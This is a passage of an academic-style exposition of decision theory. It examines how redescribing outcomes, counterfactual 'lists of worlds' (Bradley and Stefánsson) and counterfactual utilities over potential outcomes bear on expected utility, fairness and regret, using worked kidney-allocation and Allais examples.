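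Both remedies require us to judge particular preferences, which followers of David Hume refuse to do. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that no single preference is irrational, although some combinations are. He argues that this position is unstable. Without requirements of indifference, Maurice can always appeal to his preference between two ways of staying at home. Nobody could offer him that choice, because one way requires that he turned down only Rome and the other that he turned down only mountaineering. The moderate Humean must therefore allow any pattern of practical preferences, meaning preferences between things a person could choose between.

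James Dreier, who finds Humeanism attractive, tried to defend it in *Rational preference* by asking what Maurice cares about. Suppose Maurice imagines choosing between mountaineering and "home instead of Rome". If he would stay at home because he cares which alternative he is turning down, his preferences are consistent. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational, even if somebody else could invent a reason for them.

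Mamou objects that a reasonable person can fail Dreier's test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, whatever the other options are, so she fails a test designed for Maurice. Dreier could ask her about two versions of Rome instead, but in general he would have to ask about every outcome in every context. Mamou thinks this is too much to demand of someone before we call her rational.

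Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people are moved by the properties of outcomes, so outcomes differ when they differ in a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. He concluded that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to determine which outcomes count as the same. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much to Dreier's proposal, since the properties a person wants are her reasons for the preferences that Dreier asks about. They favour Dreier's principle, but would use Broome's when we can't ask the agent and her reason is obvious, as with the guest who avoids the cocaine. They also warn that asking may not work in the Allais case, because someone may say that she feared regret without recognizing the theorist's division of "nothing" into two outcomes.

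*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that any behaviour is compatible with the expected utility rule if we put no limits on desires, but replies that many respectable scientific hypotheses can't be tested in isolation either. We have good evidence that players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are, and given this, some moves they could make would violate the rule. The same applies to the hospital. Suppose the kidney may spoil while the director arranges a toss, and that she gives utility 0 to nobody getting it. With the utilities in the table, she should arrange a toss only if the kidney's chance of surviving the delay is at least 5/7. If she says these are her utilities but tosses when the chance is one half, she has made a mistake. So the axioms do constrain her, provided we have evidence of what she cares about besides the choice we are trying to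 justify.

### What does the word "fair" explain?

Bradley and Stefánsson object instead that calling one outcome fair and giving it a higher utility doesn't explain what about the toss makes Ann's getting the kidney better. The theory treats "Ann gets it by a fair toss" as a basic outcome, with no stated connection to the act that produces it. The theory would work equally well if we had attached the word "fair" to the wrong outcomes.

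Broome does explain why a toss is fair, although his explanation comes from his ethics and not from decision theory. He said in an interview that fairness requires people's claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength, and this accounts for the fairness of lotteries. If Ann and Bob had equal claims to a sack of grain, each could have half. They can't each have half a kidney, but they can each have a 50% chance of getting it. The explanation also extends to unequal claims, since a fair lottery would presumably give Ann twice Bob's chance if her claim were twice as strong.

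This answers the charge that the label is arbitrary. It also shows that the label depends on facts about chances, because we can't tell whether Bob lost fairly just from what happened to him. Bradley and Stefánsson want a theory that makes this dependence explicit, so they add propositions about what would have happened. They also object that Broome needs separate new properties for regret and fairness, while they need only one kind of addition. But fairness and regret may be different concerns, in which case Broome loses nothing by treating them separately.

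### Working the redescription out in full

Baccelli and Mongin think that people debating which distinctions to allow have overlooked other defects in redescriptions. Redescriptions are often incomplete. If a losing gambler can regret turning down 3,000, then someone who took the 3,000 can regret missing 4,000, and the final ranking depends on how these regrets balance. Redescriptions also tend to save an axiom only by making it irrelevant. Once we describe the slices by their rank on the plate, the polite guest's two choices no longer conflict, but the axiom gives us no reason to expect them. Baccelli and Mongin therefore propose developing the redescription with an established theory of the feeling in question, then checking whether the theory predicts the choice and preserves the axiom.

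Regret fails their test. Theories of regret usually compare two options state by state. Baccelli and Mongin use Allais's original prizes, but the hundred tickets from the long-odds question show the same thing. On tickets 21 to 25, the gambler wins nothing and would have won 3,000 with the safer option. A gambler who turns down the certain 3,000 and loses is in the same position. Tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing whichever option she chose, so she has nothing to regret if one of them comes up. Someone who minimizes her greatest possible regret must therefore make the same choice in both questions. A losing gambler may well feel less regret at long odds if she never learns which ticket came up, but not if she sees that it was ticket 23. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory of regret can produce the Allais pattern, but only by assuming that each option has its own separate draw.

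Disappointment predicts the choices better. It compares a prize with what the same gamble would have paid in other states. In a simple theory modelled on David Bell's, suppose that utility equals the prize in pounds, minus half of any amount by which the prize falls short of the gamble's average payout. The 80% chance of 4,000 pays 3,200 on average, so a loser falls 3,200 short and utility drops by a further 1,600. Since the chance of losing is 20%, this lowers the gamble's value by 320.

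| Option | Average payout | Expected cost of disappointment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 320 | 2,880 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 281 | 469 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 320 | 480 |

This gambler makes the majority's choice both times. But the value of winning nothing on one ticket depends on the prizes on the other tickets, which violates the sure-thing principle for money prizes. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling can both explain the Allais pattern and preserve the principle.

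They are more favourable to redescription in a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn. The successful redescription separates uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about which ball is drawn. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black has a chance of 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose these three cases are equally likely and the agent averages the square roots of the chances. Red then scores 0.58 against 0.46 for black, and "black or yellow" scores 0.82 against 0.80 for "red or yellow". This predicts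 the choices, but only because we have redescribed the states as well as the outcomes and modified expected utility theory.

Whether redescription fails in the Allais case depends on what it was meant to preserve. The disappointed gambler's values are still probability-weighted averages over outcomes such as "nothing, when the average was 3,200". Schwarz, who wrote *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, replied to Baccelli and Mongin that he would keep the simple expected utility rule and put the constraints on the utility function. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, called this approach "utterly unpractical" for regret, and he allows that they may be right for some applications. He thinks that economists who want a utility function for material goods have a different project from philosophers who want a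 general model of belief and desire. The philosophers' project still requires a utility for each of the more finely described outcomes, which is hard to derive from the usual theorems.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. With two states, heads and tails, and the four kidney outcomes, there are 4 × 4 = 16 assignments, but the hospital could carry out only four of them. It can give the kidney to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss the coin with either patient assigned to heads.

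The other twelve are contradictory. One is the constant act that yields "Bob loses after a fair toss" in both states. If Bob loses however the coin lands, he had no chance of winning, so he did not lose a fair toss. Another is the assignment that gives the kidney to Ann outright on heads and to Bob outright on tails. The coin would then decide who gets it, so neither patient would get it outright. Using another coin doesn't help, because a full description of the states would include how that coin lands too.

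Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has the same problem. To measure the mother's utilities, we would ask her to consider a lottery between giving the treat to Abbie without a lottery and giving it to Ben without one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that we can hardly expect her to have a view about this. If we leave such lotteries out, completeness may still hold, but most of the other axioms become implausible because they assume that the agent can mix any two outcomes.

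Asking the director to imagine an impossible act doesn't explain what it would mean for her to rank it, because she can't imagine a fair toss that Bob was certain to lose. She can imagine a toss and then consider only the case where he loses, but then she is evaluating an outcome, not an act. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind asked their subjects to imagine lotteries over states, but Mr. Smith can imagine a lottery that gives his wife a stipulated chance of survival because it involves no contradiction.

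We might instead treat the ranking of impossible acts as a mathematical device that fills the gaps in the director's preferences consistently, without representing any attitude of hers. But there may be many consistent ways to fill them. We could rank the constant act "Ann gets it by a fair toss" equal to the constant act "Bob gets it by a fair toss", or below it, without changing the ranking of anything the hospital can do. The theorem would give different sets of utilities in the two cases, and both sets would fit the director's real preferences equally well.

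A third possibility is to rank propositions instead of acts. "The coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney outright, or it lands tails and Bob gets it outright" is consistent, since the hospital might have chosen a patient already and the coin might happen to match that choice. The director can ask how welcome this news would be. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that Ramsey's gambles could be understood similarly, as conditional propositions. Bradley and Stefánsson think redescription looks more promising in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's, because Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions from the start and doesn't make the rectangular field assumption.

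### What the possible acts determine

Some of the director's utilities can be measured without impossible acts. Let nobody getting the kidney have utility 0 and Ann getting it outright have utility 5. We can then vary the chance that the kidney spoils before the toss. Suppose the kidney has a 5/7 chance of surviving the delay, and the director finds waiting for the toss as good as giving the kidney to Ann at once. Then a toss with a kidney that is sure to survive has an expected utility of 5 ÷ (5/7) = 7. We can measure the utility of giving the kidney to Bob outright in the same way. For these options, the scale is unique up to a positive affine transformation, as in the ordinary theorem.

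The agent's choices don't determine a separate utility for each result of the toss. The two utilities must average 7, but 6 for Ann and 8 for Bob fit those choices as well as 7 for each, because every act that might produce one result gives the other an equal chance. If we used a biased coin, or let the kidney spoil more often when Bob wins, the patients would not have equal chances, so the results would no longer be the outcomes we were trying to measure.

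The measurement also assumes that if the kidney survives, the director doesn't care that it might have spoiled. If she does care, "Ann gets it outright" and "Ann gets it outright, though it might have spoiled" are different outcomes, and we can't use the first as a prize in a gamble on spoiling. Each unrealized possibility an agent cares about removes some of the lotteries we could use to measure her utilities. In the extreme case, she cares about every chance she ran, so each outcome includes a description of the whole lottery it came from and can't occur in any other. We can then give all the outcomes of a lottery the same utility, and any numbers that preserve her ranking of the lotteries will work. If she ranks finitely many lotteries completely and transitively, an expected utility representation therefore exists, but we learn nothing from it beyond her ranking.

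Jeffrey's theory can recover some of what is lost, because the director can compare the news that Ann won a fair toss with the news that Bob did, even though she can't choose who wins. If both are equally welcome, they have the same desirability. If not, she can compare each with less specific propositions, such as "Ann won a fair toss or nobody got the kidney", which are consistent whenever their parts are. But Jeffrey's looser uniqueness clause applies, so unless her desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, the ratios between their differences remain partly conventional, however finely we describe the outcomes.

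## Can desirability be defined over combinations of actual and counterfactual worlds?

In Jeffrey's theory, the hospital director can rank the news that Ann won a fair toss, but the theory doesn't connect "fair" to what the coin could have done. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory, published online in 2015 and in print in 2017, makes this connection by adding counterfactuals to the propositions she ranks.

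Jeffrey had tried to do this himself. He wrote in 1991 that nobody had solved the problem of counterfactuals and that he expected it was unsolvable. In his theory, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. This works for "Ann gets the kidney", but it is harder to say which worlds belong to "Bob would have got the kidney on tails". Two worlds in which the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney might be alike in everything that happens and still differ on whether Bob would have got it on tails.

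### Lists of worlds

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore build propositions out of lists of worlds. The first entry in a list is the actual world, and each later entry is the world that would be actual if some supposition were true. The hospital needs two suppositions, that the coin lands heads and that it lands tails, so its lists have three entries. Write HA for the world in which the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney, and HB, TA and TB for the other three. The list (HA, HA, TB) describes a day on which the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney, but Bob would have got it on tails. On the day described by (HA, HA, TA), the same things happen, but Ann would have got it either way. (For simplicity, the coin lands one way or the other even if the hospital ignores it.)

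The first two entries match because the coin did land heads. This follows from centring, the requirement that if a supposition is true, the world that would be actual on that supposition is the actual world. Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that centring always holds, because two events may occur together by chance, and it is not obvious that one would have had to occur given the other. They leave centring out of their general model but assume it in their main theorem about expected utility. With centring, the hospital has eight possible lists.

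A proposition is a set of these lists. "Ann gets the kidney" contains every list that begins with HA or TA, while "Bob would get the kidney on tails" contains every list that ends with TB. We can combine facts and counterfactuals with "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way. An act is a conjunction of conditionals, one for each state. For example, tossing the coin and giving Ann the kidney on heads and Bob the kidney on tails is the proposition "on heads Ann would get the kidney, and on tails Bob would", which contains just (HA, HA, TB) and (TB, HA, TB).

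Indicative conditionals wouldn't serve the same purpose. "If the coin landed tails, Bob got the kidney" is useless to someone who is sure that it landed heads, so she can't think it makes things better or worse. But the director may know that the coin landed heads and still care that Bob would have got the kidney if it had landed tails.

### Averaging over the lists

The agent has a probability p and a utility u for each list. The probability of a proposition X is the total probability of its lists, and its desirability is their average utility, weighted by probability:

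Des(X) = (sum of u × p over the lists in X) / Prob(X).

Suppose that the coin is fair and the director thinks four arrangements equally likely: giving the kidney to Ann outright, giving it to Bob outright, and tossing the coin with either patient on heads. Each list then has a probability of 1/8. For the utilities, we can reuse the points given earlier by the fair-minded director, who values the other patient's chance, and by the partisan director, who favours Bob on either side of the coin. Jeffrey's convention is to subtract the overall average, which is 6 for the fair-minded director and 6.5 for the partisan one:

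| Actual world | World if heads | World if tails | Fair-minded utility | Partisan utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA | HA | TA | −1 | −1.5 |
| HA | HA | TB | 1 | −0.5 |
| HB | HB | TA | 1 | 0.5 |
| HB | HB | TB | −1 | 1.5 |
| TA | HA | TA | −1 | −1.5 |
| TA | HB | TA | 1 | −0.5 |
| TB | HA | TB | 1 | 0.5 |
| TB | HB | TB | −1 | 1.5 |

For the fair-minded director, both lists in "toss the coin with Ann on heads" have utility 1, so the toss has a desirability of 1. Giving the kidney to Ann outright has a desirability of −1, as does giving it to Bob outright. "Ann gets the kidney" has a desirability of 0, because it leaves open whether Bob had a chance. The director therefore prefers the toss to giving the kidney outright to either of them, which utilities for "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" alone could not represent.

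The convention of subtracting the average gives the tautology a desirability of 0. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) explains that this is because a tautology is never news. The desirability of any other proposition also approaches 0 as the agent becomes surer of it. A director who is certain that Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails therefore gives this fact a desirability of 0 no matter how much she cares about it, but the utilities of the lists still reflect her concern.

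A proposition with probability 0 has no desirability, so "the coin landed tails" has none once the director knows that the coin landed heads. But TB can still be the last entry in a list that she thinks possible, and what happens in TB therefore still affects how good she thinks things are.

### Why Bolker's theorem still applies

The numbers in the table came first and the preferences followed from them. A representation theorem has to go the other way, and Bolker's theorem already does this for Jeffrey's theory. Besides requiring preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, it has two axioms:

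1. Averaging: if X and Y can't both be true and X is at least as good as Y, then "X or Y" is no better than X and no worse than Y.
2. Impartiality: suppose X and Y are equally good and can't both be true. Take a proposition Z that is incompatible with both and not equally good. If "X or Z" is as good as "Y or Z", then the same holds for every other such Z.

Averaging allows the director to rank the toss above giving the kidney outright to either patient. The toss can come true in two ways, with Ann winning or with Bob winning, and it is exactly as good as each of these. It is a different proposition from "Ann gets it outright or Bob gets it outright".

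Impartiality is a test for equal probability. Let X be "Ann wins the toss on heads", Y be "Bob wins the toss on tails" and Z be "the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney outright". In the table, "X or Z" and "Y or Z" both average 0. If X were three times as probable as Y and Z, "X or Z" would average 0.5, because X, the good possibility, would have more weight. So a tie shows that X and Y are equally probable, and it shouldn't matter which Z we used. Bolker says in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging alone allows rankings that are too general for decision theory, and that impartiality ensures a ranking comes from a probability and a utility.

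Neither axiom depends on what the propositions are about. Bolker's theorem applies to any suitable collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not", and sets of lists form such a collection just as sets of worlds do. Constructing the lists was the hard part. Bradley and Stefánsson could then use the theorem without changing its proof.

The theorem requires that we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so eight lists are too few. We would have to add details, such as the exact position of a spinning pointer. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, concedes that this requirement is awkward for a theory about people with limited minds, especially if their preferences must also be complete.

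### A counterfactual is not yet a fair chance

Suppose the hospital assigns heads to Ann and tails to Bob, using a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, and the coin lands heads. Bob would still have got the kidney on tails, so the list is (HA, HA, TB), the same as after a fair toss that lands heads. The fair-minded director therefore has to value the result just as highly, although Bob had almost no chance.

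We could fix this by including the coin's chances in the description of each world. In a later book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley lets agents care about chances directly, and he attributes our concern for fair procedures partly to the chances they give people. But if the chances belong to the actual world, "Bob had an even chance" is a fact about that world, and an ethical actualist could value it without caring about any other. The kidney case is then weaker evidence that people care about counterfactuals, though the lists still describe those who do.

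### When is desirability an expected utility?

The fair-minded director maximizes a probability-weighted average of utilities, which many people would call expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson use the term more narrowly. Write S ▷ Y for "if S is or were true, then Y is or would be true". An act that yields Y₁ in state S₁, Y₂ in state S₂ and so on is the conjunction of S₁ ▷ Y₁, S₂ ▷ Y₂ and the rest. On their definition, desirability is an expected utility if, however we divide the possibilities into states, each such conjunction has a desirability of

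Prob(S₁)·Des(S₁ and Y₁) + … + Prob(Sₙ)·Des(Sₙ and Yₙ).

The definition allows state-dependent utility, where the value of an outcome can vary from state to state, but it requires that we can value what happens in each state separately and then average. For the fair-minded director's toss, the formula gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, while the toss's desirability is 1.

Bradley and Stefánsson ask what we would have to add to Jeffrey's theory to make the formula hold. In the conditions they consider, X is any proposition that rules out S, and the states S₁ to Sₙ exclude one another:

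| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| World actualism | u(w, w₁, …, wₙ) = u(w) | Once we know which world is actual, the other entries in the list don't matter |
| Prospect actualism | Des(X and S ▷ Y) = Des(X) | Given any fact that rules out S, it doesn't matter what would have happened if S |
| Restricted actualism | Des(not-S and S ▷ Y) = Des(not-S) | Given only that S is false, it doesn't matter what would have happened if S |
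| Counterfact separability | Des(S₁ ▷ Y₁ and … and Sₙ ▷ Yₙ) = Des(S₁ ▷ Y₁) + … + Des(Sₙ ▷ Yₙ) | The values of what would happen in different states simply add up |
| Fact–counterfact independence | Prob(X and S ▷ Y) = Prob(X)·Prob(S ▷ Y) | Facts that rule out S are no evidence about what would have happened if S |
| Supposition independence | Prob(S and S ▷ Y) = Prob(S)·Prob(S ▷ Y) | Whether S is true is no evidence about what would happen if S |

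Whether world actualism holds depends on how much we include in the description of a world. If the director feels guilty that Bob had no chance, we can make the guilt part of the actual world. But we can't include the counterfactual "Bob would have got the kidney on tails" in HA, because the list (HA, HA, TA) would then contradict itself.

The equivalence theorem says that, given centring, the following are equivalent for any preferences with a Jeffrey representation:

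1. Desirability is an expected utility.
2. Prospect actualism and fact–counterfact independence both hold.
3. Counterfact separability, restricted actualism and supposition independence all hold.

We can see why the conditions in line 2 are sufficient by working out an act's desirability. The act can come true in any of the states, so its desirability is an average over them, with each state weighted by its probability given the act. In the part of the average where S₁ is true, centring makes "S₁ and S₁ ▷ Y₁" the same proposition as "S₁ and Y₁". Prospect actualism lets us drop the conditionals about the other states. Fact–counterfact independence makes the probability of S₁ given the act equal to the probability of S₁. This part therefore contributes Prob(S₁)·Des(S₁ and Y₁), as the formula requires.

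### Two directors and the ways they fail

Each director in the table violates a different condition in line 3. The fair-minded director violates separability. "Ann would get the kidney on heads" and "Bob would get it on tails" each have a desirability of 0, but together their desirability is 1. She satisfies restricted actualism, since if she knows only that the coin landed tails, she doesn't mind who would have got the kidney on heads. She minds only if she also knows who actually got it.

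The partisan director satisfies separability. Ann getting the kidney on heads has a desirability of −0.75, as does Ann getting it on tails, and giving it to her outright has a desirability of −1.5. But this director violates restricted actualism. Given only that the coin landed tails, the desirability is 0, and learning that Ann would have got the kidney on heads lowers it to −0.5.

Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the partisan director's preferences can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. This is correct on their definition, but it would mislead someone who took "expected utility" in Savage's sense. Her desirabilities for giving the kidney to Ann, tossing a coin and giving it to Bob are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A person who cared only about who got the kidney would have the same desirabilities for these acts if they assigned −1.5 to Ann's getting it and 1.5 to Bob's getting it.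 But the partisan director's desirabilities for "heads and Ann gets it" and "heads and Bob gets it" are −1 and 1. Bradley and Stefánsson require the formula to use these numbers, so for them an expected utility has to fit the desirabilities she assigns to the facts as well as her ranking of the acts.

### The prize in one of two boxes

Bradley and Stefánsson also object to the probabilistic conditions, using the earlier example of the contestant who cares only about winning the prize. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and she opens the left one with probability 0.9, wherever the prize is. Winning has utility 1 and losing 0. The suppositions are that she opens the left box and that she opens the right one.

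The probability that she would win if she opened the left box is 0.5, and the same is true of the right box. If these were independent, there would be a 0.25 probability that she would win whichever box she opened, but there is only one prize, so the probability is 0. Facts and counterfactuals aren't independent either. The probability that she opens the left box and wins is 0.45, but in that case she would have lost if she had opened the right box. Supposition independence holds, because her choice of box is no evidence about where the prize is.

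We can now calculate how far the contestant violates separability. The average utility is 0.5, and she has a 0.9 chance of winning if the prize is on the left. "I would win by opening the left box" therefore has a desirability of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. So does "I would lose by opening the right box", which is true in exactly the same cases. If their desirabilities were additive, the two together would have a desirability of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

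This is an instance of a general result, which is that separability makes what would happen in one state probabilistically independent of what would happen in another. Suppose A and B are conditionals about two different states, and that B and not-B aren't equally desirable. The desirability of A is an average of "A and B" and "A and not-B". If desirabilities add up, this average equals Des(A) plus

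Des(B)·Prob(B given A) + Des(not-B)·Prob(not-B given A),

so the added part must be 0. But the tautology's desirability is also 0, which means that the same sum is 0 when we use the unconditional probabilities of B and not-B. Both can be true only if A makes no difference to the probability of B.

The contestant satisfies world actualism, since only winning matters to her, but she violates both prospect and restricted actualism. "I open the left box" has a desirability of 0. Adding "I would have won by opening the right box" lowers this to −0.5, because she can then infer that she has lost. An agent can therefore violate prospect actualism without valuing what never happened, because a counterfactual can be evidence about what did happen.

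Bradley and Stefánsson think a theory of rationality shouldn't forbid such inferences. They add that game theorists rely on them when players can't see one another's moves. For example, if a player would have done badly without making a certain move, we have some reason to think she made it.

### Does rationality require expected utility?

Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that an agent can violate the conditions in the theorem without being irrational. A follower of Savage can reply that the two boxes aren't a problem for Savage's theory, where the states are the possible locations of the prize and the contestant chooses which box to open. Opening either box has an expected utility of 0.5, and the theory doesn't restrict what she infers about the other box. The conflict arises because Bradley and Stefánsson's definition applies to every way of dividing up the possibilities, including by which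 box she opens.

A coin she doesn't control could determine which box she opens. Opening the left box would then be a state in Savage's sense, and the dependence would remain. But Savage could divide the states further, by both how the coin lands and where the prize is. He applies his formula only to outcomes described in every respect that matters to the agent.

Bradley and Stefánsson say that this restriction to maximally specific outcomes only narrows the scope of their results, and that the restricted theory would still require maximally specific counterfactuals to be probabilistically independent. A small example suggests that it wouldn't require independence. Suppose a third director cares only about who gets the kidney, with utility 1 for Bob and 0 for Ann. She gives each outright arrangement a probability of 0.4 and each toss a probability of 0.1. "Ann would get it on heads" and "Ann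 would get it on tails" are then far from independent, because each has a probability of 0.5 but together they have a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.25. Yet the formula gives every arrangement the right value, which is 0 for giving the kidney to Ann, 0.5 for either toss and 1 for giving it to Bob.

The formula goes wrong only for incomplete descriptions of what would happen. The description "Ann would get the kidney on heads" has an average utility of 0.1, because it makes it likely that the hospital has already chosen her. The formula gives 0.25, because it still treats the result on tails as an even chance. This error matters for a theory of how welcome any news would be, but not for Savage, who ranks only complete acts.

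Savage's followers can also restrict the theory to states that are probabilistically independent of the acts. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that decision theorists already recognize this restriction, but reply that it isn't enough, because the value of what happens may still depend on what would have happened. They are right about the fair-minded director, because her values of −1, 1 and −1 still don't fit the formula even though the coin is fair whatever the hospital does and we have described who gets the kidney in each state. Preferences like hers are therefore the main argument against expected utility, and the example of the two boxes adds less to that argument than Bradley and Stefánsson suggest.

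The dispute is partly about what counts as an outcome. If we treat a whole list of worlds as one outcome, the fair-minded director's desirabilities are expectations of the list's utility. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that these expectations don't come from valuing each state separately, and a defender of the broader sense of "expected utility" can agree.

### How probable is a counterfactual?

As we saw, Bolker's looser uniqueness clause applies to this theory unless desirability is unbounded in both directions. If we apply its transformation to the fair-minded director, with a = 1 and c = 0.5, we get a second reading of her preferences:

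| | Original reading | Transformed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each list with a toss | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Probability of each list without a toss | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Desirability of a toss | 1 | 0.67 |
| Desirability of giving the kidney outright | −1 | −2 |
| Probability that the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability that Bob would have got it on tails, given that it landed heads and Ann got it | 0.5 | 0.75 |

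Both readings give each of the four actual worlds a probability of 0.25, because each world contains one list with a toss and one without. They therefore assign the same probabilities to the coin landing heads, to each patient getting the kidney, and to every combination of these facts, and differ only on what would have happened. Even if we had independent evidence of everything the director believes about the coin and the recipient, we couldn't tell from her preferences whether she thinks Bob's lost chance is fairly likely and moderately valuable, or thinks it is more likely and its absence is worse.

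Impartiality can't help because it tests for equal probability only between equally good propositions, and a toss and an outright gift aren't equally good for her. We could ask her directly whether she thinks the two are equally likely. If she does, only the original reading fits.

Mongin and Baccelli object that Bolker's uniqueness clause is too weak for Bradley's attempt to derive Savage's theory from Jeffrey's. Bradley replies that his derivation relies mainly on Joyce's theorem, which supplements preferences with the agent's comparisons of probability. He adds that another theorem, which he proved in 2007 for a version of Jeffrey's theory with conditionals, relies on preferences alone. Stronger theories can therefore fix the numbers, but the theory of lists uses only Bolker's axioms, so its ambiguity remains.

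Bradley also doesn't think we should settle the numbers by asking the agent to compare, for example, Ann's getting the kidney given heads with Bob's getting it given tails. Each condition sets a different standpoint, and he doesn't think a person can judge from both at once without already having at least rough desirabilities. Once we have them, we can calculate such comparisons. He measures the desirability of Y given S as Des(S and Y) − Des(S), which is how much Y adds if S is true.

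### Does the value of a counterfactual come from facts?

If desirability is an expected utility, the desirability of a counterfactual follows from probabilities and the desirabilities of facts:

Des(S ▷ Y) = Prob(S)·(Des(S and Y) − Des(S)).

The counterfactual that Y would be true if S were true matters only because S might be true. In *Desirability of Conditionals*, Stefánsson (2016) argues that the desirability of counterfactuals doesn't always reduce to the desirability of facts.

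In the partisan director's case, the formula gives 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5 for "Ann would get the kidney on heads", but the table gives −0.75. The other −0.25 comes from the lists on which the coin lands tails. These have half the weight, and the director thinks they are worse by 0.5 on average if Ann would have got the kidney on heads.

Another director, an actualist, has the same probabilities but cares only about who actually gets the kidney, with a utility of −1 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Both directors assign the same desirability to every fact about the coin and the recipient. But for the actualist, "Ann would get the kidney on heads" has a desirability of only −0.5. So no formula can calculate the desirability of a counterfactual from the probabilities and the desirabilities of the facts alone, because the directors agree on all of these but assign the counterfactual different desirabilities.

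### Are there facts about what would have happened?

Some philosophers doubt that these desirabilities are about anything. Alan Hájek thinks most counterfactuals are false. In an example Bradley discusses, Sophie didn't go to a parade at which Pedro danced. Hájek denies that she would have seen him dance if she had gone, because she might have stood in the wrong place or looked away at the crucial moment.

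Bradley replies that, by the same reasoning, it would also be false that she wouldn't have seen him. But if she had gone, she would either have seen him or not. He agrees that nothing in the actual world settles which, and concludes that the world listed under the supposition that she went must make the counterfactual true. *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (Stefánsson 2017) goes further and treats such facts as primitive, which Bradley doesn't commit himself to. He thinks the lists need only the possible worlds that philosophers already use, and he defends the lists by how well they explain the way people think and choose.

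Hájek could accept that Sophie would have either seen Pedro or not, without accepting of either outcome that it would have happened. The lists exclude this position because each has exactly one world for each supposition. Their usefulness is a good reason to use them to describe what people care about, but a weaker reason to think that there is always a fact about what would have happened.

This doubt applies less to the kidney case than to Sophie's. If the hospital had assigned tails to Bob and would have kept its word, we know that Bob would have got the kidney on tails. It is harder to say what someone regrets if she turned down a lottery ticket and the organizers then cancelled the draw. Perhaps she would have won, but there may be no fact about which number they would have drawn.

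## Does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem hold for utilities over potential outcomes?

Statisticians use a simpler version of these lists. When they study a medical treatment, they describe each patient by what would happen under every available decision, and call these results the patient's potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923, and Donald Rubin revived it in 1974. Only one of a patient's potential outcomes occurs, because a doctor can't both give a drug and withhold it.

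Bradley and Stefánsson's agent weighs lists of worlds by her own probabilities, so her preferences may not fully determine her utilities. If an agent could instead rank lotteries over potential outcomes with given probabilities, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem might apply. Its uniqueness result is stricter, since it fixes utilities up to a choice of zero and unit.

### A doctor who counts causing a death as worse

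Suppose a doctor can give a patient either the standard treatment or a new drug, and the patient will then live or die. She thinks it is worse to kill a patient with the drug than to let one die whom the drug would have saved. These utilities fit her view, with the unit set so that killing a patient who would have lived costs 1:

| Kind of patient | Standard treatment | New drug | Advantage of the drug |
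|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dies either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the drug would save them | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The drug would kill them | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

A standard utility depends only on the decision and its realised outcome, so it must assign the same number to every death that follows the drug. But the doctor assigns 0 to the death of a patient who would have died anyway and −0.5 to the death of one who would otherwise have lived. Her utility is a counterfactual utility, which depends on the decision and all the potential outcomes.

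Suppose the drug would save twelve of every hundred patients and kill eight. More patients would survive with the drug, but its expected advantage is 0.12 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 1 = −0.02, so the doctor keeps the standard treatment. She would switch only if the drug saved more than two patients for each one it killed.

Several statisticians have proposed utilities like this as a formal version of "first, do no harm". They also point out that survival rates can hide harm. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) cites an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a treatment has the same average benefit for men and women but is safe for women and harmful for men.

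### Applying the theorem to a larger set of outcomes

Critics doubted that utilities over potential outcomes could be coherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki replied in a May 2026 paper, revised that August. They keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but change what the agent ranks to all lotteries over a richer set of outcomes. Each outcome consists of a decision, the result that every available decision would have for the patient, and the features of the case, such as the patient's age.

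If her ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity, there is a counterfactual utility u such that she prefers the lottery with the higher expectation of

u(d; y₀, y₁, x).

Here d is the decision, y₀ and y₁ are the results of the standard treatment and the drug, and x is the features of the case. The utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Koch and colleagues didn't need a new proof because the original theorem doesn't depend on what the outcomes contain.

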